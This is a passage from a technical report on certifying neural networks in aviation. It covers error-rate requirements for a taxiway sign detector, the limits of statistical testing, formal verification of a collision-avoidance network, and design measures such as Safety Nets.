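The post-processing confirms a sign if at least *x* of the twelve results are detections, in any order, where *x* is the *confirmation threshold*. The component loses the sign when the number of misses reaches *y* = 12 − *x* + 1. With a threshold of six, for example, it loses the sign at seven misses, because only five detections remain.

Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. If misses are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability of losing the sign:

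P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *y* to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are misses. With *y* = 7 and *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and eight or more add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ target. The probability reaches the target when *p* is about 0.124.

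Solving the formula for neighbouring thresholds gives the following limits.

| Detections needed to confirm | Misses that lose the sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 17% |

Pai reads a slightly wider range off a graph, from 8.7 to 17.7 per cent, and settles on six detections and a miss rate of 10 per cent. The main requirements that follow are:

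- The component fails to confirm fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.
- The post-processing confirms a sign whenever at least six of the twelve results are detections.
- The network misses the sign in at most 10 per cent of the test images that contain one.
- The network's generalisation error is at most 12.4 per cent.
- The tolerable miss ratio is at most 0.187.

For this detector, the generalisation error is the miss rate over all sign images seen in service. Since nobody can measure this rate exactly, Pai sets a stricter limit for the test set, 10 per cent instead of 12.4 per cent. The gap allows for error in the estimate, and Pai's bound requires 26,393 independent images to keep that error within half the gap.

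The *tolerable miss ratio* is the share of misses allowed in one detection vector. Pai takes the average number of misses, 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, adds one standard deviation, √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.04, and divides the sum by 12. The result is just over two misses in twelve, although the component can tolerate six. If a network misses exactly 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, about one vector in nine will have three or more misses, so developers who applied the ratio to every vector would reject a network that meets all the other requirements. The ratio makes more sense as a warning level than as a limit on each approach to a sign.

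### Why the threshold cannot simply be lower

A threshold of five would let the network miss the sign in more images but would also make false alerts more common. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10 per cent of images that contain none, and that these errors are independent. A ten-minute taxi at ten images per second yields about 500 separate sets of twelve images. The crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in four with a threshold of six, and about two false alerts per taxi with a threshold of five.

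Pai considers only taxiing with a sign present, and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until the method also covers false alerts. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with detecting cars by laser, has the opposite gap. Its target limits only wrong detections, and the paper calls for a second target to limit missed cars, because missing a car can be more dangerous.

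According to Pai, the 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution with limited justification, although they acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. They arrived at a threshold of five and a permitted miss rate of 19 per cent. Under the binomial formula, that combination loses a sign with probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. A developer could therefore build a network that met the 2024 requirement but exceeded the budget that the requirement was meant to protect.

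The two studies also define the component differently. In the 2024 version, the confirmation step belongs to the braking controller, and the component is only the network. Pai moves the step into the component, so the safety objective applies to confirmed signs and the network gets its own, much looser figure per image. Developers who compare error rates between projects need to know whether each rate is for confirmed signs or for single images.

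### When misses come together

The formula assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. At ten images per second, the aircraft moves about one and a half metres between images, so successive images of a sign look almost the same. The network has no memory of earlier images, so it tends to give nearly identical ones the same answer. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

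Pai accepts that the images are not independent. If its misses were completely dependent, the network would either detect the sign in all twelve images or miss it in all twelve. With a miss rate of 10 per cent per image, the network would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Real behaviour lies between these extremes. A *beta-binomial* model can represent it by letting the miss rate vary from one approach to the next around an average of 10 per cent. The more the miss rate varies, the more strongly misses within one approach are correlated.

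| Correlation between misses in one approach | Chance of losing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.005% | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.018% | just within it |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | about 40 times |
| 0.3 | 4.4% | about 220 times |
| 1 (completely dependent) | 10% | 500 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01, at which the miss rate typically differs by only about three percentage points between approaches, uses up nearly all the margin. Pai gives no measured correlation for the detector, but a value that low would be surprising for video of a single sign taken over about a second.

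The detector that fails in low sun shows the same effect without any statistical model. Suppose low sun is behind one sign in 50 and the network misses every image of those signs. If it misses about 8 per cent of images of other signs, its overall miss rate is 10 per cent and it meets the requirement per image. But it loses at least one sign in 50, 100 times as many as the target allows. To stay within the target, such a condition would have to affect fewer than one sign in 5,000, even if the network were perfect the rest of the time.

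Pai offers two arguments for keeping the formula. The first is that it only sets the requirements, and developers must then verify the component with realistic, correlated image sequences. The second is that random misses lie between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong, so requirements based on them are the minimum acceptable.

The first argument supports the requirement for the whole component, since a test on complete approaches would reveal the signs lost in low sun if it included enough approaches in those conditions. It does not justify the limit of 10 per cent per image, because a network can meet that limit and still lose far too many signs. The second argument does not account for networks whose misses cluster. These networks also fall between the best and worst cases, but they lose more signs than they would if their misses were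 random. The image figure is therefore useful as a training target, but only testing against the requirement per sign can show whether the component is safe enough.

*The missing link* (2021) addresses the same problem in automated driving. It uses the term "linking expression" for the formula that connects errors in single images with dangerous sequences of errors, and allows a different expression for each condition because conditions affect how the errors relate to one another. The sign detector would have one formula for clear weather and another for glare, each with its own miss rate and correlation. Engineers would then weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

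A formula that assumes a detector's errors are independent can be misleading, as a road-vehicle example shows. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector missed 10 per cent of images independently, the chance that any given nine images were all misses would be one in a billion. An ordinary detector would then have a figure that resembles the one for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. But the misses would not be independent in a patch of fog, which would affect many consecutive images.

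Departures from the binomial model are dangerous when they come from conditions that last for the whole approach, but others are harmless. The sign looks larger as the aircraft approaches, so the network may well miss more of the early images than the late ones. If its chance of missing each image were 20 per cent for the first six and zero for the last six, its average miss rate would still be 10 per cent, but it could never miss seven images.

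### How many signs, and which images

Halving the budget depends on assuming two signs per flight, which suits a long flight between familiar airports better than a day of short hops. If an aircraft flies for one hour and passes six signs, its hourly share of the budget is still 10⁻⁴, so each sign may use only 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Pai's design, at 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, would use three times that amount. To comply, the network would have to miss no more than about 8.4 per cent of images instead of 12.4 per cent.

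The image figure changes only modestly for a target twelve times stricter because the formula responds steeply to *p*. For the same reason, a developer can greatly underestimate the risk if the test set is easier than real operation. Even with independent misses, a network that misses 10 per cent of test images but 15 per cent in service would lose a sign with probability 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 13 times the predicted value and more than three times the target.

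Pai therefore requires test data that represent operational conditions, and notes that the miss rate can drift if those conditions change over the years. So developers have to state how long they expect the mix of inputs to stay the same. EASA wants them to decide in advance which data to record in service and which values would show that an assumption no longer holds. For this system, the record could include the number of signs per flight and the lighting on each approach, since the required performance depends on both.

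How developers count their test data also matters. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* treats a whole recorded sequence as one independent unit unless someone shows that the individual images are independent. By that rule, a hundred recorded approaches of twelve images each provide a hundred independent units of evidence about the detector, not 1,200.

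Pai's analysis also assumes a working, stable camera, uncorrupted data, pre-processing that adds nothing misleading, and no other object that looks like a No Entry sign, so it doesn't cover a dirty lens or a similar-looking advertisement beside the apron. Pai proposes counting errors on abnormal inputs against the same allowance as ordinary errors. If abnormal inputs accounted for 3 of the 12.4 percentage points, 9.4 would remain for ordinary errors. Nobody has yet worked out how to divide the allowance for this system.

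### Stricter targets

The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *WG 114 TechTalk 2 Casestudy* assigns a related sign reader level D when it only informs the pilot, level C when it can trigger an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B when it supports autonomous ground operations of an unmanned aircraft.

Pai derives figures only for a minor failure condition. The other rows of this table come from applying the same steps to the stricter objectives, with the same one-tenth share, two signs, four hours and threshold of six.

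| Severity | Target per sign | Permitted miss rate per image, if misses are independent | A condition in which the network always fails must affect fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 12% | 1 sign in 5,000 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 6% | 1 sign in 500,000 |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3% | 1 sign in 50 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1.6% | 1 sign in 5 billion |

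The last column shows why it would be reckless to treat the move from a minor to a catastrophic failure condition as an ordinary engineering improvement, even though the third column requires only a cut in the miss rate from 12 to 1.6 per cent. At the catastrophic level, a single unrecognised lighting condition that affected one sign in a million would exceed the target by a factor of 5,000 but barely change the average miss rate.

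The method provides no way to establish that such conditions are rare enough, or to choose a correlation when nobody can measure it at these levels. It also sets no target for false alerts, which would matter much more if the system braked the aircraft without asking the pilot. Pai's architecture has a single channel, so one failed element disables the whole function. Pai defends this as a cautious starting point, because redundancy could allow the component a looser target. For a catastrophic failure condition, however, the rule against single failures would exclude a single-channel design whatever its miss rate.

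## How much testing and formal analysis can reveal

To find out whether the sign detector meets its target, developers can test its network on a sample of inputs or use a solver to check whether a property holds for every input in a region.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose the detector loses no sign in *n* test approaches, which are independent of one another and a random sample of those the aircraft will make in service. If the detector's true rate of lost signs is *q*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95 per cent confidence, engineers find the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

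(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. About 3,000 trials without an error therefore support an error rate below 10⁻³, and about 3 billion support a rate below 10⁻⁹.

The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure. A detector that loses one sign in 1,000 would complete 3,000 approaches without a loss about one time in 20. To calculate the probability that a particular detector is good enough, engineers also need a starting estimate and Bayes' rule.

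The table applies the formula to the braking system's targets per sign, for a test fleet that makes 100 independent approaches a day.

| Severity | Target per sign | Approaches needed without a lost sign | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 | 5 months |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 million | 41 years |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 150 million | 4,100 years |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 15 billion | 410,000 years |

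If the detector loses a single sign during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and showing that the detector meets the minor target then takes about 23,700 approaches. If the developers then retrain the network, the count starts again from zero.

If *q* is the share of approaches on which a particular shortfall loses a sign, the same expression gives *m*, the chance that the tests miss that shortfall. Tests on 3,000 random approaches are almost certain to reveal a lighting condition that affects one sign in 50, but they have a 55 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in 5,000 and a 99.7 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in a million.

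A bound of 10⁻³ also applies only to the average over all conditions. If the 3,000 clean approaches divide evenly among 20 combinations of weather and lighting, each combination has 150 approaches and a bound of about 2 per cent. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each must rise to about 4 per cent. Supporting 10⁻³ separately in every combination would require at least 60,000 approaches.

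### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

This arithmetic was a problem for software researchers long before neural networks were used in aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would run for an average of 114 years before any of them failed. To stay within that limit, a system that processes ten inputs per second, as the sign detector does, can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

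Finding and fixing faults during testing does not improve a program fast enough to meet the target in a practical time. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time between failures less than fourfold.

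Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayes' rule to work out what failure-free running is worth. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run without failure throughout testing has even odds of running that long again without failure. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts feasible testing at about 10⁵ hours and the combined operating life of all aeroplanes of one type at about 10⁹. With those figures, a program that passes every hour of testing has a one in 10,000 chance of running for the life of the fleet without failure.

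Littlewood and Strigini consider the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour reasonable. Even at that rate, a system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate by testing that a system meets the target.

Rushby argues that for conventional software, the missing confidence comes from close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code, which can justify a belief that the program has no faults. If the probability that it has none is 90 per cent, the program has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however long the fleet flies. Developers of a learned model have training data instead of explicit requirements and a readable design, so they have much less to base such a belief on. A good record on earlier projects adds only a little confidence. Even if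 the first five projects all succeeded, the sixth would have a one-in-seven chance of falling short, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion.

Butler and Finelli show that it is risky to test several different versions to a moderate level and multiply their failure rates, because the versions may not fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and a majority vote decides the output. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 10⁸ hours. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more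 often than independence would predict.

### What can invalidate the bound

Even at modest targets, the rule of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are independent and represent service conditions, and the developer has not used them to choose the model.

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to violate with camera images. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a runway detector developed at Xwing, an autonomous-flight company. Its test set has 3,488 images from only nine flights. If the detector got every image right, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.09 per cent with 3,488 independent trials and 28 per cent with nine. The useful figure lies somewhere between, and developers can find it only by measuring how strongly errors cluster within a flight.

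Reusing a test set also weakens the bound, though less visibly. A network with an error rate of 10⁻³ has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error. If developers try 20 such networks on the same set, and the networks fail on different images, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The developers would keep that one and report a clean result. They can correct for this by doubling the number of trials, provided they know how many networks they tried. Durand and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard, in which a separate certification team keeps the test data and runs the model on it. The team may describe the failures to the developers in general terms, but does not give them the failing images for retraining.

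Simulation can supply millions of trials, but they are evidence about a simulated world. Say the detector gets through three million independent simulated approaches, which supports an error rate below 10⁻⁶ in the simulator. If one real approach in 1,000 contains something that the simulator cannot reproduce, such as an unusual reflection from a wet taxiway, the network might fail on all of these. The bound for real operation is then:

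10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻³

More simulated approaches would not improve it. To show that such gaps affect fewer than one approach in 1,000, engineers would have to compare the simulator with about 3,000 real approaches and find no discrepancy that matters. Durand and colleagues also want flight tests to validate any simulator. Their training data includes 5,000 synthetic images, but their test set contains only real ones.

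A bound can also become invalid when operating conditions change, because an error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Durand and colleagues trained their detector on every runway the company expected to use, at 65 airports and the alternates for diversions. This should improve its performance on those runways, but a good result there is weak evidence of how it will perform at a new destination. Separate bounds for each condition help when only the mix of conditions changes. If the bound is 4 per cent in each of 20 conditions, it is also 4 per cent for any mixture of them, whereas an overall bound of 10⁻³ may no longer hold if a snowy winter changes the mix.

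### Bounds from learning theory

The test-set bound requires data that played no part in training. Learning theory also provides *generalisation bounds* that work from the training data themselves. The difficulty is that training picked the model because it did well on those data, so the bound has to allow for the luckiest of all the models that training could have picked. With *n* independent training examples and confidence 1 − δ, every model in a family of *N* satisfies:

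true error rate ≤ training error rate + √( (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* )

Unlike a test result, this does not require developers to set data aside, and it lets them see before training how the amount of data they need grows with the model's complexity.

For image networks the result is usually too loose to use. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, belongs to a family with ln *N* of about 22 million. With Xwing's 23,442 real training images, the margin would be about 22, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The developers would need more than 100 billion images to reduce the margin to one percentage point. The bound is so loose because it covers every network in the family, including those that have memorised their training images, regardless of which network training produced. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that take the trained network into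 account, but these still assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data.

If developers apply the formula to one finished model and a separate test set, *N* is 1 and the large term disappears. Pai's requirement of 26,393 test images matches a two-sided version of this formula, with a margin of 1.2 percentage points and 99.9 per cent confidence. That margin suits a permitted miss rate of 12.4 per cent, but much smaller targets require far more images because halving the margin takes four times as many. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure rule would take 3 billion trials, fewer because it applies only to a run with no errors.

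All of these bounds concern how often a network fails, without showing where, and any of them can miss a shortfall that is rare enough.

### Proving a property for a whole region

A solver can find rare failures because it does not depend on a sample containing them. Most solvers work on networks whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly.

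Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 2, and two units. One outputs *x*. The other outputs *x* − 1 if *x* is above 1, and zero otherwise. The network's response *y* is the output of the first unit minus twice the output of the second. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, so the solver looks for an input that makes *y* greater than 1:

- With the second unit off, *x* is at most 1 and *y* = *x*. For *y* to exceed 1, *x* would have to exceed 1, which is a contradiction.
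- With the second unit on, *x* is at least 1 and *y* = *x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2 − *x*. For *y* to exceed 1, *x* would have to be below 1, which is again a contradiction.

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 2. If any case had allowed one, the solver would have returned a counterexample, a specific input for which the network violates the property.

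The number of cases can double with each added unit, so a network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. Solvers avoid checking most cases individually by calculating limits on each unit's output and discarding whole groups of cases at once, but they still cannot handle large networks.

Cofer divides unintended behaviour into three kinds that developers should look for. Poor generalisation appears on new inputs between the training examples, instability appears when a small disturbance causes a large change in the response, and poor robustness appears near the edge of the ODD. A solver is well suited to checking for instability because engineers can state precisely that no disturbance below a given size may change the response, even if they don't know the correct response.

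### What Marabou found in a collision-avoidance network

The Boeing network that Cofer and two colleagues examined with the Marabou solver was small enough for this kind of analysis. It has eight inputs, such as the distance and angle to the intruder, and two layers of 64 units. Its single output is a turn rate of up to three degrees per second in either direction. It learnt by trial and error in a simulator, which penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route. It had already been used in a controlled flight test with two light aircraft.

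The team first examined what happens exactly 2,000 metres from the intruder. They derived a formula for whether the distance is about to shrink, then used Marabou to search for situations in which a turn could have prevented this but the network did not command one. Marabou found such situations for every intruder angle the team tried, probably because the two aircraft rarely reached that boundary in simulation, so the network had little training there.

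They then picked five sets of inputs and checked whether a small disturbance could reverse the direction of the turn. For one set, changing the normalised inputs by no more than 0.02 changed a hard left turn to a right turn. An aircraft receiving slightly noisy position data could alternate between the two.

For its last analysis, the team specified what the aircraft should do in six typical encounters and checked whether the network could deviate from this. It could in five of the six. In one of these, it could fail to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In the sixth encounter, where both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the analysis proved that the network behaves as expected throughout the region the team specified.

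These proofs cover only some of the possible inputs. Marabou accepts only linear relations, but one of the network's inputs depends on another through a sine, so the team had to fix the angle to the goal in each analysis. They also assumed equal speeds when they studied the 2,000-metre boundary, and sampled the intruder's angle instead of covering its full range. Even if they had found no counterexamples, the angles between the samples would have remained unchecked. The counterexamples they did find hold despite these limits, because each is a concrete input that anyone can run through the network.

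The analysis also dealt with one response at a time. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of responses, each of which changes the next input. *Reachability analysis* tracks all possible positions step by step and checks whether any leads to a collision. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) applied it to five of the 45 networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, those for aircraft at the same altitude, together with the logic that switches between them. Two tools guaranteed safety in every scenario proposed, even with some uncertainty about the starting position.

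### Why camera images are harder

A one-megapixel colour image gives a network three million input values, compared with eight for the Boeing network, and image networks have millions of weights. Durand and colleagues reject formal solvers for their runway detector because the solvers are slow and work only on small, simple networks.

Stating the property to be verified is the harder problem, and faster solvers would not remove it. An engineer can describe "an oncoming aircraft 2,000 metres away" with a few ranges of numbers, but cannot describe a No Entry sign that way in pixels. According to Durand and colleagues, most methods instead consider slight changes to individual pixels, which can represent realistic sensor noise but not changes in brightness or scale. They add that methods that handle such changes either modify the training process or require a complete model of how the camera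 forms an image.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that every proof needs an accurate formal description, which is also harder to write for a camera than for the collision-avoidance network. The network's description consists of geometry and aircraft motion, which engineers understand well, while the camera's would have to include dirt, glare and every object beside the taxiway.

Cofer concludes that developers may be able to show that a small network with a few well-defined sensor inputs has no unintended behaviour, but that they cannot yet do this for complex networks. For some functions, developers can choose to make the model small enough to check exhaustively. For the rest, they have to combine testing with statistical methods for finding failures more efficiently.

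### Searching the operating conditions

Durand and colleagues vary the conditions in which the camera takes the picture, such as distance and weather, rather than individual pixels. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, runs the detector on simulated images for a few combinations of conditions. It then fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts whether the detector would fail under other combinations. The method uses these predictions to choose which combinations to test next. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often each combination occurs in operation.

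The case study set a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, for a failure condition classed as major. It considered only two conditions, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target. The team had stopped early on purpose to show what a developer could do with a bad result. The surrogate predicted failures mainly far from the runway, so one option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of it, where the detector would meet the target.

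Random testing would need about 30,000 independent trials to support 10⁻⁴. The surrogate needs far fewer because it assumes that failures lie next to one another. If the detector fails at 3.1 and 3.3 miles, it probably fails at 3.2. This is reasonable for distance, but the surrogate would miss an isolated failure between two sampled points, or one caused by something outside the two chosen conditions, such as snow. The estimate also has no confidence interval. Each sample is a single position, while the target is per approach, and an approach passes through many positions. A developer would still need a calculation like Pai's to relate the estimate to the target.

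*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), by a group from Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid, sets out ten steps for validating a network that predicts structural strength at the design stage. The group looks for failures in the results of tests already done, whereas Xwing's method chooses new test cases to find them. From 26 inputs describing the loads on a section of fuselage, the network predicts six *reserve factors*, one for each way the structure could fail. They run from 0, an extreme risk of failure, to 5, a very low one.

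On about a million test cases, the predictions for one of these factors fitted the true values almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. But when Lacasa and colleagues plotted the individual errors, they found a small number of very large ones, far more than a normal distribution would produce. In some of these cases, the network seriously overestimated the strength of the structure, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Their 90 per cent prediction interval extends only about 0.045 either side of the prediction, but it does not show how large the errors are in the worst 10 per cent of cases.

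Sorting the errors by location showed that they varied much more for a few of the fuselage's lengthwise stiffeners than for the rest. An engineer could then collect more data for those parts. Searching every combination of inputs this way is not feasible, because 26 inputs have about 67 million combinations. The paper instead recommends asking experts and ranking the inputs by how much the network relies on them.

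The pipeline also checks the test set. It measures the distance from each test case to the nearest training case and compares this with the usual distances between training cases. A test case that is too close is almost a copy and makes the network look better than it is, while one that is too far away lies in a region that the training data barely cover. Lacasa and colleagues accept a test set if at least 95 per cent of its cases fall between these extremes. For taxiway video, a check like this could show that a test set is full of near-duplicates, but not that the training and test data both lack snow.

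### From perception errors to the whole system

An error in a single image matters only if it leads to an unsafe movement. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate the chance of this in three steps:

1. They divide the possible positions of the vehicle into small tiles, record how far off the perception system's estimates are in each tile, and put a confidence interval around the probability of each size of error.
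2. A program called a model checker searches all the error probabilities within those intervals for the worst combination, and calculates the lowest chance that the vehicle completes its task safely.
3. They collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the errors there still fall within the original intervals.

The result guarantees a minimum probability that the vehicle is safe if the model fits the new environment, and gives a level of confidence that the model does fit.

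The experiments used simple simulated tasks and did not involve aircraft. In one, an agent had to reach a point on a map despite noisy estimates of its position. The map had 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. In the unchanged environment, the agent succeeded in every trial, but the method could guarantee a success rate of only 58 per cent because it assumes the worst case at every step. The method's confidence that the model still fitted was between 65 and 78 per cent. In ten environments with a large added bias, the agent's success rate was between 3 and 50 per cent, and the confidence fell to zero in all ten.

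The method therefore recognised large changes reliably. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not establish whether these belonged inside or outside the model, but smaller changes may matter most for an aircraft. The confidence figure is also the median over all tiles, so it can look good even when the model fits badly in a few of them. In their other experiment, a simulated car used camera images to climb a hill, and the guarantee reached 99.9 per cent from starting points near the goal. The model for this task already had about 23,000 transitions, and Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's main limitation.

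Breaking the system into parts can stretch a limited testing budget. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car's emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The manufacturers guarantee the radar if the car ahead is wide enough and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera system does. Engineers can prove this and spend all their tests on the remaining conditions.

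If the proof covered 90 per cent of driving, 3,000 error-free tests in the other 10 per cent would support an overall error rate below 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. Testing the whole system would take about 30,000 trials to support the same bound. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees for the same amount of computing in both their driving and drone case studies. The gain depends on whether the manufacturers' guarantees are true and how well engineers know how often they apply, so engineers have to count doubts about either as part of the verification uncertainty.

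### Shortfalls that each activity can and cannot reveal

| Activity | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on independent, real samples | Failures more frequent than about 3 in *n* | Rarer failures, and conditions missing from the data |
| Splitting test results by condition | Failures concentrated in a recorded condition | Failures tied to something nobody recorded |
| Generalisation bounds | A model too complex for the amount of training data | Where the model fails, or the effect of new operating conditions |
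| Solver analysis of a network | Any violation of the stated property in the chosen region, however rare | Violations of properties nobody stated, or outside the region |
| Reachability analysis | Sequences of responses that end in a collision | Collisions that involve motion outside the assumed model |
| Simulation guided by a surrogate | Connected regions of failure across the chosen conditions | Isolated failures, and effects the simulator does not reproduce |
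| Analysis of individual errors | Rare large errors and dangerous biases that averages hide | Errors too rare to appear in the test set |
| Probabilistic verification with new data | Perception errors that add up to unsafe movement, and large changes in the environment | Small changes in the environment, and poor fit in a few places |

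## Reducing the risk by changing the design

Verification may leave a developer with a known shortfall, or with conditions in which finding no shortfall is weak evidence that none exists. More testing lowers only *m*, the chance that verification misses a shortfall. A design change can also lower *p*, the chance that the shortfall exists, or *u*, the chance that nothing else stops its effect. Some design changes make the effect less severe.

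### Retraining on the doubtful cases

If a sign detector fails in low sun, its developers can collect more pictures of signs in low sun and retrain it. This lowers *p* for that shortfall, provided the new pictures resemble what the camera will see in service. But retraining also produces a new network, and the old test results do not apply to it.

Networks can differ even when the data and training method stay the same. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes about 60,000 networks trained in the same way on a standard set of small photographs. Of these, 60.7 per cent classified one particular test image correctly. A retrained sign detector could therefore keep the same average score but make mistakes on different signs.

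Retraining can also use up test data. If the developers move their 20 failed low-sun images into the training set, they have none left to test with. Suppose they allocate half of the braking system's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ lost signs to low sun. At an airport where the sun is behind one sign in 50, the new detector may then lose at most one low-sun sign in 200. To support that limit, the developers need about 600 independent low-sun approaches without a loss, and they must also repeat the tests in all other conditions. Retraining takes much less work before the main test campaign than after it.

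### Giving the function less to do

The braking system has to recognise signs from 85 metres away because it works at taxiing speeds up to 30 knots. If it worked only up to 20 knots, it would need only 52 metres for the same reaction time, decision time and braking, and a sign would look about 1.6 times as large in the first image. The easier task would lower *p*, and having a smaller range of distances to test would lower *m*. But the crew would get no alert above 20 knots, when the aircraft takes longest to stop.

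Developers can also reduce the function's authority. A detector that alerts the crew has less severe failure conditions than one that applies the brakes, but it can't stop the aircraft if the crew do not react.

### Choosing a model that is easier to analyse

Delseny and colleagues write that linear models have good mathematical properties and give results that are easy to interpret, but perform poorly on problems that are complex or have many inputs. Neural networks handle many inputs well but have many parameters. A simpler model is therefore realistic for a function with a few well-defined inputs, such as collision avoidance, but seldom for one that processes camera images.

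A simpler model can leave less doubt even if it is more likely to have a shortfall. If a complex model has a 10 per cent chance of a shortfall and tests miss it 20 per cent of the time, the chance of a hidden shortfall after a clean result is 2.2 per cent. If a simpler model has a 15 per cent chance of a shortfall but analysis misses it only 5 per cent of the time, that chance is 0.9 per cent. The simpler model may also make more ordinary errors, but developers can measure these and count them against the target. If the errors exceed the target, the model is unsuitable even if it is easy to analyse.

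### Safety Nets

For a few functions, developers can check every valid input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems at the German Aerospace Center (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

The systems imitate early versions of ACAS X, a new generation of collision avoidance. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds in advance and stored the results in tables. The horizontal tables for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, need at least 4 GiB of memory (about 4 billion bytes), while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can imitate the tables in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong. A *Safety Net* corrects these errors:

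1. Developers train the network on every entry in the original table.
2. They run it on every entry again and compare its answers with the table.
3. They store the correct answer for each entry that the network got wrong in a smaller table of exceptions.
4. In flight, the computer looks for the current input among the exceptions and uses the network only if it is not there.

The combined system gives the same answer as the original table for every entry. A less accurate network needs more memory for exceptions but doesn't change the answers. Developers don't need separate test data, because the training data contains every entry the network will be given. They want the network to memorise that data, which would normally be a fault.

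| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Valid inputs | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
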